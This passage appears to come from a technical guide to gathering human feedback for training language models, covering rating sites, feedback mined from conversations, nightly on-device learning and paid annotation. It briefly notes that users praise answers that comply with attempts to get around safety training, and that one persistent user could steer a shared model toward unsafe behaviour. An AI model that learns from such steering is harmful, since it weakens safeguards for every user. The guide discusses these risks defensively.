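### A national site for French

Large English-language sites offer little to a team building a model for another language. French accounts for about 1.5% of messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3.4% in WildChat, or roughly 90,000 exchanges in WildChat's first release. In October 2024 the French Ministry of Culture and the state's digital agency opened compar:IA to collect more French data. Visitors tick a box to allow reuse of their data and can then start typing without an account (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). Two unnamed models answer, and visitors can react to a single message or vote on the whole conversation. The site then reveals the models' names and estimates the energy they used.

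Visitors to compar:IA judge answers much more often than ordinary users do. The project reports more than 675,000 pairs of answers and about 208,000 preferences in its current release. Visitors therefore judged nearly one pair in three, while Meta received one heart per thousand messages. The comparison isn't exact, but it shows that a site can collect much more feedback when people visit it to judge answers.

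The data's licence, Etalab 2.0, generally allows free reuse, but answers from proprietary models and some open ones may be used only for analysis and evaluation. A developer who wants to train on preference pairs therefore has to check which model wrote each answer. This restriction doesn't apply to the prompts. Before publication, the team uses a language model to check for personal information and drops the whole conversation where it finds any, which removes about 5% of conversations.

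It is hard to tell how much the collection has improved French models. In October 2025 the team surveyed people who had requested access to the data. Only 25 replied, and eight of them (32%) said they had used it to train models.

The votes partly reflect how answers look. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed the French votes that named a winner, using a Bradley-Terry model with added terms for formatting, length, readability and vocabulary. This estimated how each feature was linked to winning after accounting for which models wrote the answers. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in vocabulary variety with 17% higher odds. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, these differences would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% for bold text and 54% for vocabulary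 variety.

These effects are modest for a single vote but add up across a ranking. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues don't claim that the adjusted ranking is closer to the truth, and comparisons with outside tests did not support that claim. Bold text can help a reader find the main point, and models that use it may also write better answers. But a reward model trained on these votes would learn to favour bold text whether or not it helped, so a developer should check for this before using the votes.

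The French site compar:IA has begun pilots in Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania, and Termignon and colleagues hope to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language. Danish had only 1,240 prompts in February 2026. The Polish research institute IEŚ (2026) reports that Estonia has a public leaderboard where users compare several models' answers to the same prompt for fluency and accuracy. For a national-language model, even a few thousand prompts from such a site could be more useful than a million in English, since they show what people ask in that language and how they phrase it.

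### What visitors to a rating site can't provide

Visitors to compar:IA choose to use it and know that other people may read what they write. Termignon and colleagues expect this to keep out confidential work and sensitive questions, and they consider law and healthcare poorly represented. A tenant whose landlord is keeping a deposit, for example, may not want to explain the dispute on a government website. Schools and universities use compar:IA heavily, and science, technology and education account for about a third of its topics. That mix might suit the university's model quite well but would be a poor match for a small company's customer-service model.

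The sites can't easily correct for who visits. compar:IA doesn't ask for age, occupation or education, so nobody can give more weight to the groups that rarely take part. It also keeps no lasting record of which votes came from the same person, so Zilinskas and colleagues couldn't correct for visitors who voted many times.

Most conversations are also brief. Only 11% of the French votes came after more than one exchange, while about 41% of WildChat's conversations went beyond one. The link between bold text and winning was much weaker in the longer conversations. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that users chose whether to continue, so conversation length may not be the reason. Still, a developer whose users hold long conversations should be wary of votes that mostly follow a single answer. A blind vote also can't show whether a model's advice worked, or whether people come back to the model,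 since they don't know which one they used.

The votes are also spread thinly over many models. Zilinskas and colleagues' main analysis covers 137,113 votes, an average of about 2,400 for each of the 116 models, though some models had little more than 100. If votes followed the same mix of topics as prompts, about 3.5% would concern law, giving the average model about 80 votes on legal questions. That would be enough to reveal a serious weakness but too few to train a reward model for law. The imbalance can be much greater where one model is the default. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the most popular version of Vicuna had 490,712 conversations, compared with 2,241 for Claude 2.

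## Reading feedback out of ordinary conversation

People who use a chat model for their own purposes seldom rate its answers, unlike visitors to a rating site. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users leave thumbs ratings. But users often write what was wrong with an answer, because they still want a good one. A tenant who asked about a legal deadline and got general advice might reply, "No, I asked how long the landlord has." Developers can look for such remarks in conversations they have already collected.

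### Finding the remarks

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted these remarks into five kinds. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M with more than one exchange. Excluding those that were offensive or not in English left 223, of which 77 contained at least one remark about an answer.

| Kind of remark | Example | Cases found |
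|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error only | "You're wrong" | 13 |
| Thanks or praises the model | "Thank you" | 9 |

About a third of the conversations contained feedback (the researchers say roughly 30%). This figure excludes conversations that ended after one answer, where the user had no chance to comment. Only about a third of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M continued past the first answer, so the share among all conversations is probably closer to one in nine.

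To check the labels, a second annotator labeled part of the sample. The two annotators agreed on which conversations contained feedback with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance and 1 means they always agree.

A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave an open language model, Mixtral 8x7B, a description of the five kinds of feedback and told it to copy out any matching text. A short program discarded anything that didn't appear in the user's messages. On the hand-labelled conversations, the model extracted 134 remarks, 58 of which matched the 101 that the researcher had found. Precision, the share of extracted remarks that were correct, was 43%, and recall, the share of real remarks that the model found, was 58%.

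Some of the errors are debatable. One user asked a model how it worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The method counted this as a request for clarification, while the researcher saw a new question. The prompt had to list the kinds of feedback. When it asked only for text that showed how satisfied the user was, the model extracted 693 passages, and none matched. Liu and colleagues later wrote a more detailed prompt for GPT-4o-mini, but the model was right only 55% of the time when it had to label every follow-up message in a conversation as praise, complaint or neither.

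The method extracted 173,859 remarks from LMSYS-Chat-1M, with about 15 complaints for each expression of praise. If the university's 10,000 daily messages make up 5,000 conversations and its users comment at the same rate, the method would extract about 870 remarks a day. At 43% precision, about 370 of those would be real. In a month, the university would have about 11,000 real remarks mixed in with about 15,000 false ones.

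Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, to imitate 8,448 answers that users had praised. A human annotator preferred the trained models' answers to the starting models' in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the starting models had only learned to continue text, so any examples of chat would have helped them. Knowing which answers users liked helped only a little more. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the largest model beat its starting version 75% of the time after training on the same number of randomly chosen answers, 78% after training on the praised answers, and 79% when the researchers also used complaints, through KTO. With two other automatic judges, the advantage of praised answers over random ones was 4 and 6 points.

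Users also sometimes praise a model for complying when it should have refused. Liu and colleagues found that messages whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that many of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M were attempts to get around a model's safety training. A developer who trains on praised answers without checking them could therefore undo some of that training.

### From a complaint to a changed model

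A complaint often explains how to fix the answer, but KTO uses only the fact that the user was unhappy. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a method that trains on the words of the complaint instead. The method relies on chat models often being able to correct an answer once the user's objection is in the prompt.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer YES or NO (the prompt $x$). The model writes, "YES, water is wet" (the answer $y$), and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only" (the follow-up $o$). The developers add the follow-up to the prompt, with a note saying that it is a future message that should guide the answer. Then they compute how likely the model would have been to write each token of its old answer. The model doesn't write a new answer at this stage.

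Each token gets a score, called its advantage:

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_i$ is the token and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it. Suppose the model gave "YES" a probability of 0.90 without the complaint and 0.92 with it. The advantage is about 0.02, so training hardly changes that token's probability. If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.03, the advantage is about −3, and training makes the comma much less likely and the model more likely to stop after "YES". The words after the comma may have advantages near zero, because a model that has already written a comma has to continue somehow. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

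The developers use the advantage in place of the reward in a policy gradient update, the kind Cursor uses for Tab. On average, this has the same effect as training the model to answer without the complaint as it would if it had seen the complaint, which is a form of self-distillation. The method needs no reward model, annotator or second answer. Follow-ups unrelated to the answer also have little effect on training. When a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the advantages were close to zero.

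The method does require the model to treat the complaint as an instruction. If the model used it only as evidence of what the earlier answer had been, Bayes' rule would give

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \frac{P(o \mid x, y)}{P(o \mid x)}$$

Users are more likely to complain about length after a long answer, so this model would give the long answer a higher probability, and training would reinforce the mistake. The note in the prompt and the model's earlier training in following instructions have to prevent this. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect the method to work best with models that can reliably interpret a follow-up.

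They tested it on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. These conversations contained about 50,000 follow-ups. None of the four models in the experiment had generated the answers, so the data was off-policy for all of them. The next table gives scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

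| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, trained on examples | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

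Qwen3 4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but no other gain exceeded 2.6 points. The same model lost 1.2 points, or about six of 500 prompts, on ArenaHard's hard prompts, which mostly concern mathematics and code. Each result has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points at scores this low, so both the loss and the larger Qwen model's gain of 1.5 points could be due to chance.

Even small gains are useful here, because the training answers came from older and often worse models. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B only to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell by half, to 18.9. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the follow-ups. This also suggests that a model with fewer users can learn from complaints about other models' answers.

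Selecting conversations is a bigger problem for a small service. WildFeedback kept only about 3% of WildChat, and Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this matters little because conversations are abundant. At 5,000 conversations a day, the university would need more than four months to collect a set that size. It could collect 14,000 unselected conversations with more than one exchange in little more than a week. In a test with a random sample of that size from WildChat, Qwen3 8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 2.6 for selected conversations, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Most other changes were even smaller, so the university could try unselected conversations without much risk but shouldn't expect much from them.

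### Noisy feedback or poor judges

Liu and colleagues had tried a more direct way to use the content of complaints. They gave GPT-4o-mini the user's request, the original answer and the complaint, and asked it to write a better answer. For comparison, they also had it answer the request from scratch. When a reward model scored both answers against the original request, it gave a higher score to the one informed by the complaint in only 19% of comparisons. When they added the complaint to the reward model's input, the figure rose to 48%.

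Liu and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on about 20,000 rewritten answers at a time. On the short questions of MT-Bench, models trained on answers informed by complaints did better than models trained on answers written from scratch in three of four comparisons and tied in the fourth. On WildBench's longer questions, they did worse in all four. With data from WildChat, for example, Mistral scored 31.8 after training on answers informed by complaints and 51.7 after training on answers written from scratch. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

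Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that the main problem is the judging. They had a small model, Qwen3 8B, and a large one, Gemini 3 Flash, revise faulty answers with and without users' feedback. Some of the faulty answers came from real conversations. Others were good answers in which the researchers had planted a fault, for example by removing the condition from a command so that it deleted every record instead of only the inactive ones. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the fault and compared pairs of revisions without being told which had used feedback. The table's last row covers only pairs in which the revision with feedback fixed the fault and the other didn't.

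| | Real conversations, small model | Real conversations, large model | Planted faults, small model | Planted faults, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed without feedback | 26% | 70% | 43% | 86% |
| Fixed with feedback | 53% | 89% | 78% | 96% |
| Judge preferred the only fixed answer | 54% | 34% | 81% | 55% |

Feedback doubled the small model's success on real conversations. But when only one answer was fixed, the judge preferred it little more than half the time for the small model and about a third of the time for the large one. The judge could also declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily choose the faulty answer in the other cases.

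The results for real conversations are less reliable than they look. When a person checked 63 of the verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the fault, agreement was low (kappa = 0.24). Errors in these verdicts also affect the 54% and 34% figures, because the researchers used the verdicts to pick the pairs. If a revision that supposedly fixed the fault hadn't done so, the judge may have been right to reject it. The test also measures whether a revision addressed the user's remark, which favors the revision written using that remark.

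The planted faults are better evidence because the researchers knew what each fault was and kappa was 0.81. Even there, when only one of the large model's answers fixed the fault, the judge preferred that answer just 55% of the time. This may be because judges do worse on faults they cannot fix without help. In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions correctly in 88% of cases where it could fix the fault without feedback, and in 72% of cases where it needed feedback. Users' remarks may therefore be most valuable on the faults that automatic judges most often miss.

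The planted faults also give an estimate of how much an explanation helps. In a smaller test, Qwen3 8B fixed 49% of the faults without feedback, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. Learning only that something was wrong, as from a thumbs-down, therefore gave about a third of the benefit of the full explanation.

Poor judging explains Liu and colleagues' training results less well than it explains their reward model's preference for answers written from scratch. WildBench used different questions, so its judge didn't have to determine whether a particular complaint had been resolved. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit of revising answers to carry over to training, but they didn't train a model on the revised answers to test this.

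Their data suggests another explanation. A model that checked the remarks classed only 48% of them as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with most of its decisions. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan has given useful feedback for that conversation, but a model that learns to answer the original request with a vegan recipe will get it wrong for most people. Liu and colleagues trained on both kinds of complaint, which would produce the loss of attention to instructions that they suspected.

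A reasonable procedure for a team with few users is to separate general complaints from personal ones, train only on the general ones, and then check whether the new model still makes the mistakes users pointed out. A person should do at least some of the checking. That is more practical for the university, with a few hundred remarks a day, than for a company with millions.

### When one user supplies much of the data

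On a small service, a few people can shape what the model learns. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on follow-up messages from one simulated user who wanted short, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 interactions, the trained model matched that user's preferences better than the original model in more than 85% of comparisons. When the researchers reversed the preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

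A personal assistant should adapt like this, but if a shared model did, one persistent user could change its answers for everyone. The experiment is an extreme case, because the model had no other users and another language model supplied both the reactions and the verdicts. Still, the researchers warn that their method can't distinguish honest follow-ups from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, which is another reason to limit how much any one user's feedback counts. A small service could also train a second copy without feedback from its most active user and compare the two.

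Such a limit doesn't protect privacy. Corrections often contain facts that people would want to keep private, as when a tenant explains that the deposit is late because of a divorce. Language models can memorise text and repeat it to other people, and Liu and colleagues name such leaks as a risk of training on conversations. Removing names helps less when there are few users. If a company has only 20 customers, an unusual project or complaint may be enough for the others to recognise who wrote it.

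Users also need to know what they are agreeing to. Most people understand that a service receives the messages they type, but fewer would expect it to study how they move the mouse. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers, and tracked their gaze by webcam, with their consent. When these signals were added, the accuracy of predicting which of two answers a worker preferred rose from 55% to 64%. Mouse movements contributed more than gaze, partly because people had to scroll through long answers. The gain would be attractive to a small service, but the study covers only 695 comparisons. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, so ordinary visitors may be harder to predict.

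A small service can ask each user individually for consent to train on their conversations. That consent may mean less if users depend on the organisation asking, as students depend on their university. It is also hard to withdraw later, because deleting a conversation from the logs doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it. The developers would have to retrain the model without that conversation.

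Training a separate adapter for each person avoids some of these problems. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model to change its behaviour while the original weights stay fixed, so deleting the adapter removes what the model learned from that person. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) reports training adapters for 100 people on a phone, in a median of three minutes each. The median person had 36 records. On a film-tagging task, scores rose by 12.0 points across all queries but only 2.7 for the average user, and people with longer histories gained more.

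*MobileFineTuner* (2025) describes a longer trial, in which each user's phone trained a small model every night for three months on questions about that user's smartwatch records. An automatic judge scored the personalised models higher than the original model, and the raw records stayed on the phones. Neither system learned from users' reactions. Separate adapters also don't help new users, because the shared model learns nothing from earlier users.

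### Learning every night from a user's reactions

If conversations never leave a device, no annotator can check them, so software has to select which parts of the day's work to learn from. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this kind of selection in 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. It is a single-author preprint funded by a company that owns the work, and all its users were simulated, so its results are useful mainly as a warning about what can go wrong.

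In most of the runs, a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 shopped for a simulated user in WebShop, an online test shop. It attempted 30 tasks a day, and the user reacted to each attempt in words. A judge then selected attempts for the model's adapter to train on overnight. Every run included regular tests on 50 other shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

When the judge had access to the true outcome of each attempt, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its score averaged 55 after one week but 27 after two weeks. Giving it the user's reactions as well didn't prevent the decline. In five runs of that kind, each lasting a year, the average score peaked at 52 and ended at 5.

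Kongsilp then had a separate small model do the judging. This judge read only the user's request and reaction, and did not learn during a run. It worked fairly well while the simulated user reacted plainly. The next experiment introduced more lifelike users, who sometimes thanked the model for trying and left without buying anything. A new version of the judge counted such thanks as approval. In three of five runs, the model trained on one to three of these failures on the first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

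A third version of the judge first decided whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored the reaction if not. On recorded reactions, it mistook polite complaints and farewells for success in 1.0% of cases, compared with 15.8% for the second version. This comparison overstates the third version's advantage, because its instructions included an example almost identical to the farewells that had caused the collapses. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the runs that used true outcomes, but the fifth collapsed after learning from a single farewell.

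The four surviving runs then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at least 90% of their lessons were successes. The cautious judge accepted only about two lessons a day. Some earlier runs had fewer lessons and kept their gains for the two weeks they lasted, so the shortage of lessons may not explain the decline. Kongsilp proposes limiting the judge that has true outcomes to two lessons a day, which would be a good test of this.

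Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score, where −1 would mean that runs with a larger share of failures always finished lower. The figure overstates the effect, as Kongsilp acknowledges, because a collapsed model can only produce failures to learn from. It also combines runs with very different judges, and the correlation is −0.61 without the runs that used true outcomes. The first night is a fairer comparison because the models were all still about equally capable. In seven of the 20 runs with a separate judge, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven runs finished between 0 and 3. Of the other 13 runs, only one finished below 28, and its model never learned anything.

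These collapses may be more sudden than they would be in ordinary chat. Almost all the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase instead of running out of steps, and the purchases didn't get better. A lesson in which the model bought nothing therefore taught the opposite of that skill. A chat model has many skills to learn, so one bad example might do less damage, but it might also be harder to notice.

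In the last experiment, the model worked in customer service, and the simulated customers couldn't tell whether it had succeeded because they never saw the database it had to change. One customer asked the model to cancel all their flights and thanked it warmly, although it hadn't completed the task. The judge correctly classified such thanks as sincere, but 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failed tasks. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had completed 25% of airline tasks and 11% of retail tasks in its exams, so choosing lessons at random might have done about as well.

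That model's overall exam score fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days, and to 13% in runs where the judge knew the true outcomes. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% isn't statistically significant. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where final scores were 2% after learning from customers' thanks and 35% after learning from true outcomes. Kongsilp recommends trusting a reaction only when the user could check the result. Kongsilp also suggests waiting for later evidence, such as a returned item or a cancelled booking, but hasn't tested whether a model could learn from it.

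## Paid annotation

A team that pays people to judge answers can give them time to check the model's work, which Kongsilp's simulated customers couldn't do. The team can also choose the questions and show annotators its own model's latest answers. Even Meta relied on annotators for its character service. For a team with few users, the main obstacles are that annotation costs money and that annotators judge answers to questions they never asked.

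### A six-week contract

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF Book, describes buying judgments from a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators. In his example, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks.

Small buyers can have trouble getting a contract. Vendors can't organise enough people to meet demand, so they prioritise customers with large budgets and well-known brands. According to Lambert, some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. The default terms often forbid buyers to release the results openly. This would be a serious problem for a university that wants to publish its data, so it needs to settle the matter before signing.

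The buyer and the vendor then agree on written instructions, which have to cover cases where two good qualities conflict. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators that truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness. Annotators could still prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, except on high-stakes subjects such as medical or legal advice. By these rules, they should prefer a vague but accurate answer to the landlord question over a detailed one that invents a deadline.

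Annotators can easily misunderstand written instructions. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, the researchers gave the vendor Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had judged themselves. The researchers and Scale's annotators still chose the same text just 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with 25% for random guessing among four texts. Talking through examples seems to help more. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that its researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest pairs of summaries, and on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Some of that extra agreement may only reflect one researcher persuading another.

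Once the contract starts, the university picks prompts, has its current model write two or more answers to each, and sends them to the vendor, which returns judgments in weekly batches. In the first weeks, the university looks for misunderstandings and corrects the instructions. It should expect to discard more of these early batches than of later ones. It then trains on the good judgments and sends out answers from the improved model, so the judgments stay on-policy. Lambert says the aim is for the data to visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week.

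This schedule is hard on first-time buyers. Vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, so a buyer that falls behind can't easily postpone the next batch. It may then pay for judgments of answers from a model it already knows is flawed. Lambert thinks buyers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model. A first-time buyer can reduce this risk by running the whole training process on a free public dataset before the first paid batch arrives.

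### What forty contractors achieved

Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. InstructGPT is an old model, but its paper describes the annotators in unusual detail.

OpenAI found its contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts. Ouyang and colleagues wanted roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the replies. They also asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, because the law prevented hiring by demographic group.

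The contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. They also wrote many of the prompts, as the next table shows.

| Training stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Training the reward model on rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning, without human labels | 0 | 31,144 |

The first row overstates how much the contractors wrote, because OpenAI built several training examples from each of their templates. Customers supplied 80% of the prompts for the rankings and all of the prompts for reinforcement learning. A team without users could therefore copy OpenAI's first stage but would have to find prompts elsewhere for the other two.

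Rankings were an efficient way to collect pairs. Each contractor saw between four and nine answers to a prompt and put them in order. Ranking $K$ answers gives

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 ranked prompts therefore produced somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before OpenAI removed ties. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were separate judgments, the reward model overfitted after seeing the data once. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

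OpenAI hired a second group of contractors without the screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the first group, so there is no sign that screening made people more consistent. The second group produced no training data, yet preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on the choices of the rest. The models had 72.4% accuracy in predicting the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% for the others.

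These results are encouraging for a small team because they suggest that 40 people can teach a model more than their quirks. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. But both groups of contractors came from the same two suppliers. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether older people elsewhere would have agreed with them.

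### HelpSteer3-Preference

Few developers have since released human judgments on this scale. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preferences used for models.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs of answers judged by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The team took prompts from WildChat and ShareGPT and generated new answers with 17 models. Scale AI supplied annotators for general questions, science and code, and a company called Translated supplied them for other languages. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and code annotators needed experience as software engineers.

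Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better. They could search the internet but not use a language model, and had to explain their choice in a sentence or two. The team kept the three judgments that agreed most and removed any pair where even those three were far apart. Agreement among the remaining judgments was very high, with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, of 0.89.

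That figure is a poor guide to how far people agreed before the filtering. Suppose five annotators give a pair scores of 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2, where positive scores favour the second answer. The filter keeps the three closest scores, 2, 2 and 1, which show near-perfect agreement that the second answer is better, although two of the five annotators preferred the first. Ignoring the minority is probably right when the disagreement is about a wrong date, but when it is about taste, the filter hides a real difference of opinion.

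Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA tested how useful the judgments were by training reward models on different parts of the data, each starting from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The table gives accuracy on two tests of whether a reward model scores correct answers higher than incorrect ones. In RM-Bench, the worse answer may contain an error as small as one word. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

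| Training data | Pairs collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA's previous collection | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| General questions | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Other languages | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All four parts | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

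The best results, 82.4% and 73.7%, exceed the previous records of 70.1% and 64.3%. The new judgments account for only part of the improvement, because the same starting model trained on the previous collection reached 77.3% and 68.6%.

Training on fewer than 5,000 pairs from people with science degrees worked as well as training on the full collection of 40,000. Adding the pairs in other languages to the English ones lowered both scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the conflict between the two sets to answer length. The reward model trained on English pairs was right 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. The accuracy of the model trained on other languages fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Translated's annotators gave mostly mild preferences while Scale's gave strong ones, perhaps because of their training or because the prompts in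 other languages were easier. A buyer who splits a contract between vendors may therefore get a dataset with two standards of judgment.

Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Its score on ArenaHard rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the reward model trained on English pairs, but only to 69.8 with the one trained on other languages, which had done best on RM-Bench. Malik and colleagues found a similar gap between benchmark accuracy and usefulness in training. But the difference in ArenaHard scores could have other explanations. Each chat model was trained on prompts from its reward model's data, so the lower-scoring one was trained on prompts in other languages. And if the machine judge on ArenaHard favours long answers, a reward model with the same bias would inflate the score.

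The pairs are free to download under a licence that allows commercial use, but they don't replace paid annotation. None of the 17 models is the university's, so all the judgments are off-policy for it. The pairs are even less useful to a national-language team. They cover 13 languages besides English, but Chinese makes up 30% of the non-English pairs, Polish makes up 2.2% (about 180 pairs), and Danish isn't included.

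### What a judgment costs

NVIDIA didn't publish what it paid, but another project published enough detail for an estimate. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. That comes to £15,750 for 68,371 rated answers, or about 23 pence for one answer and 46 pence ($0.60 at the time) for two. These figures include pay for the time people spent on a survey and on writing their own prompts, but not the recruitment site's fees.

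That price is also low because the task was easy, with answers of at most about 50 words. The average HelpSteer3 item has about 1,000 words of conversation and answers, which take about four minutes just to read. If checking facts and explaining the choice bring the total to ten minutes, each rating costs about $2 at the same hourly wage.

What matters to the buyer is the cost of a pair it can use. If one rating costs $p$, $k$ people rate each pair and the buyer discards a share $d$ of the pairs, each usable pair costs

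$$c = \frac{p\,k}{1-d}$$

Suppose the university discards half of the pairs from the first two weeks and an eighth of those from the other four, or a quarter overall. With three raters each paid $2 per pair, a usable pair costs $6/0.75, or $8.

The next table applies the formula to several kinds of work, assuming a quarter is discarded each time. The last row assumes that a specialist costs $60 an hour and needs 20 minutes. These figures are only an illustration because specialists' pay varies widely.

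| Work | Price per rating | Raters per pair | Cost per usable pair | Pairs for $10,000 | Pairs for $100,000 | Pairs for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | $0.60 | 1 | $0.80 | 12,500 | 125,000 | 1.25 million |
| Long answers | $2 | 1 | $2.67 | 3,750 | 37,500 | 375,000 |
| Long answers | $2 | 3 | $8 | 1,250 | 12,500 | 125,000 |
| Long answers, specialists | $20 | 3 | $80 | 125 | 1,250 | 12,500 |

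These figures cover wages only. A vendor also has to cover recruitment, management and profit, so real contracts will buy fewer pairs. If a $500,000 contract produced as many pairs as HelpSteer3 contains, each pair would cost about $12.

Even so, the table gives a sense of scale. With $10,000, the university could pass Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 comparisons if one person rated each pair, but not if three did. With $100,000, it could buy more pairs with three raters each than HelpSteer2-Preference contains. The university's own page collects about 3,000 votes a month from users, which would cost about $8,000 to buy from annotators at $2.67 each.

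In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each annotator had disagreed with the researchers independently, agreement would have risen to $0.72^3 + 3 \times 0.72^2 \times 0.28$, or 81%. So the annotators tended to differ from the researchers on the same pairs of summaries, either because the summaries were close in quality or because the annotators misunderstood the task in the same way, and paying for more annotators doesn't fix either problem.

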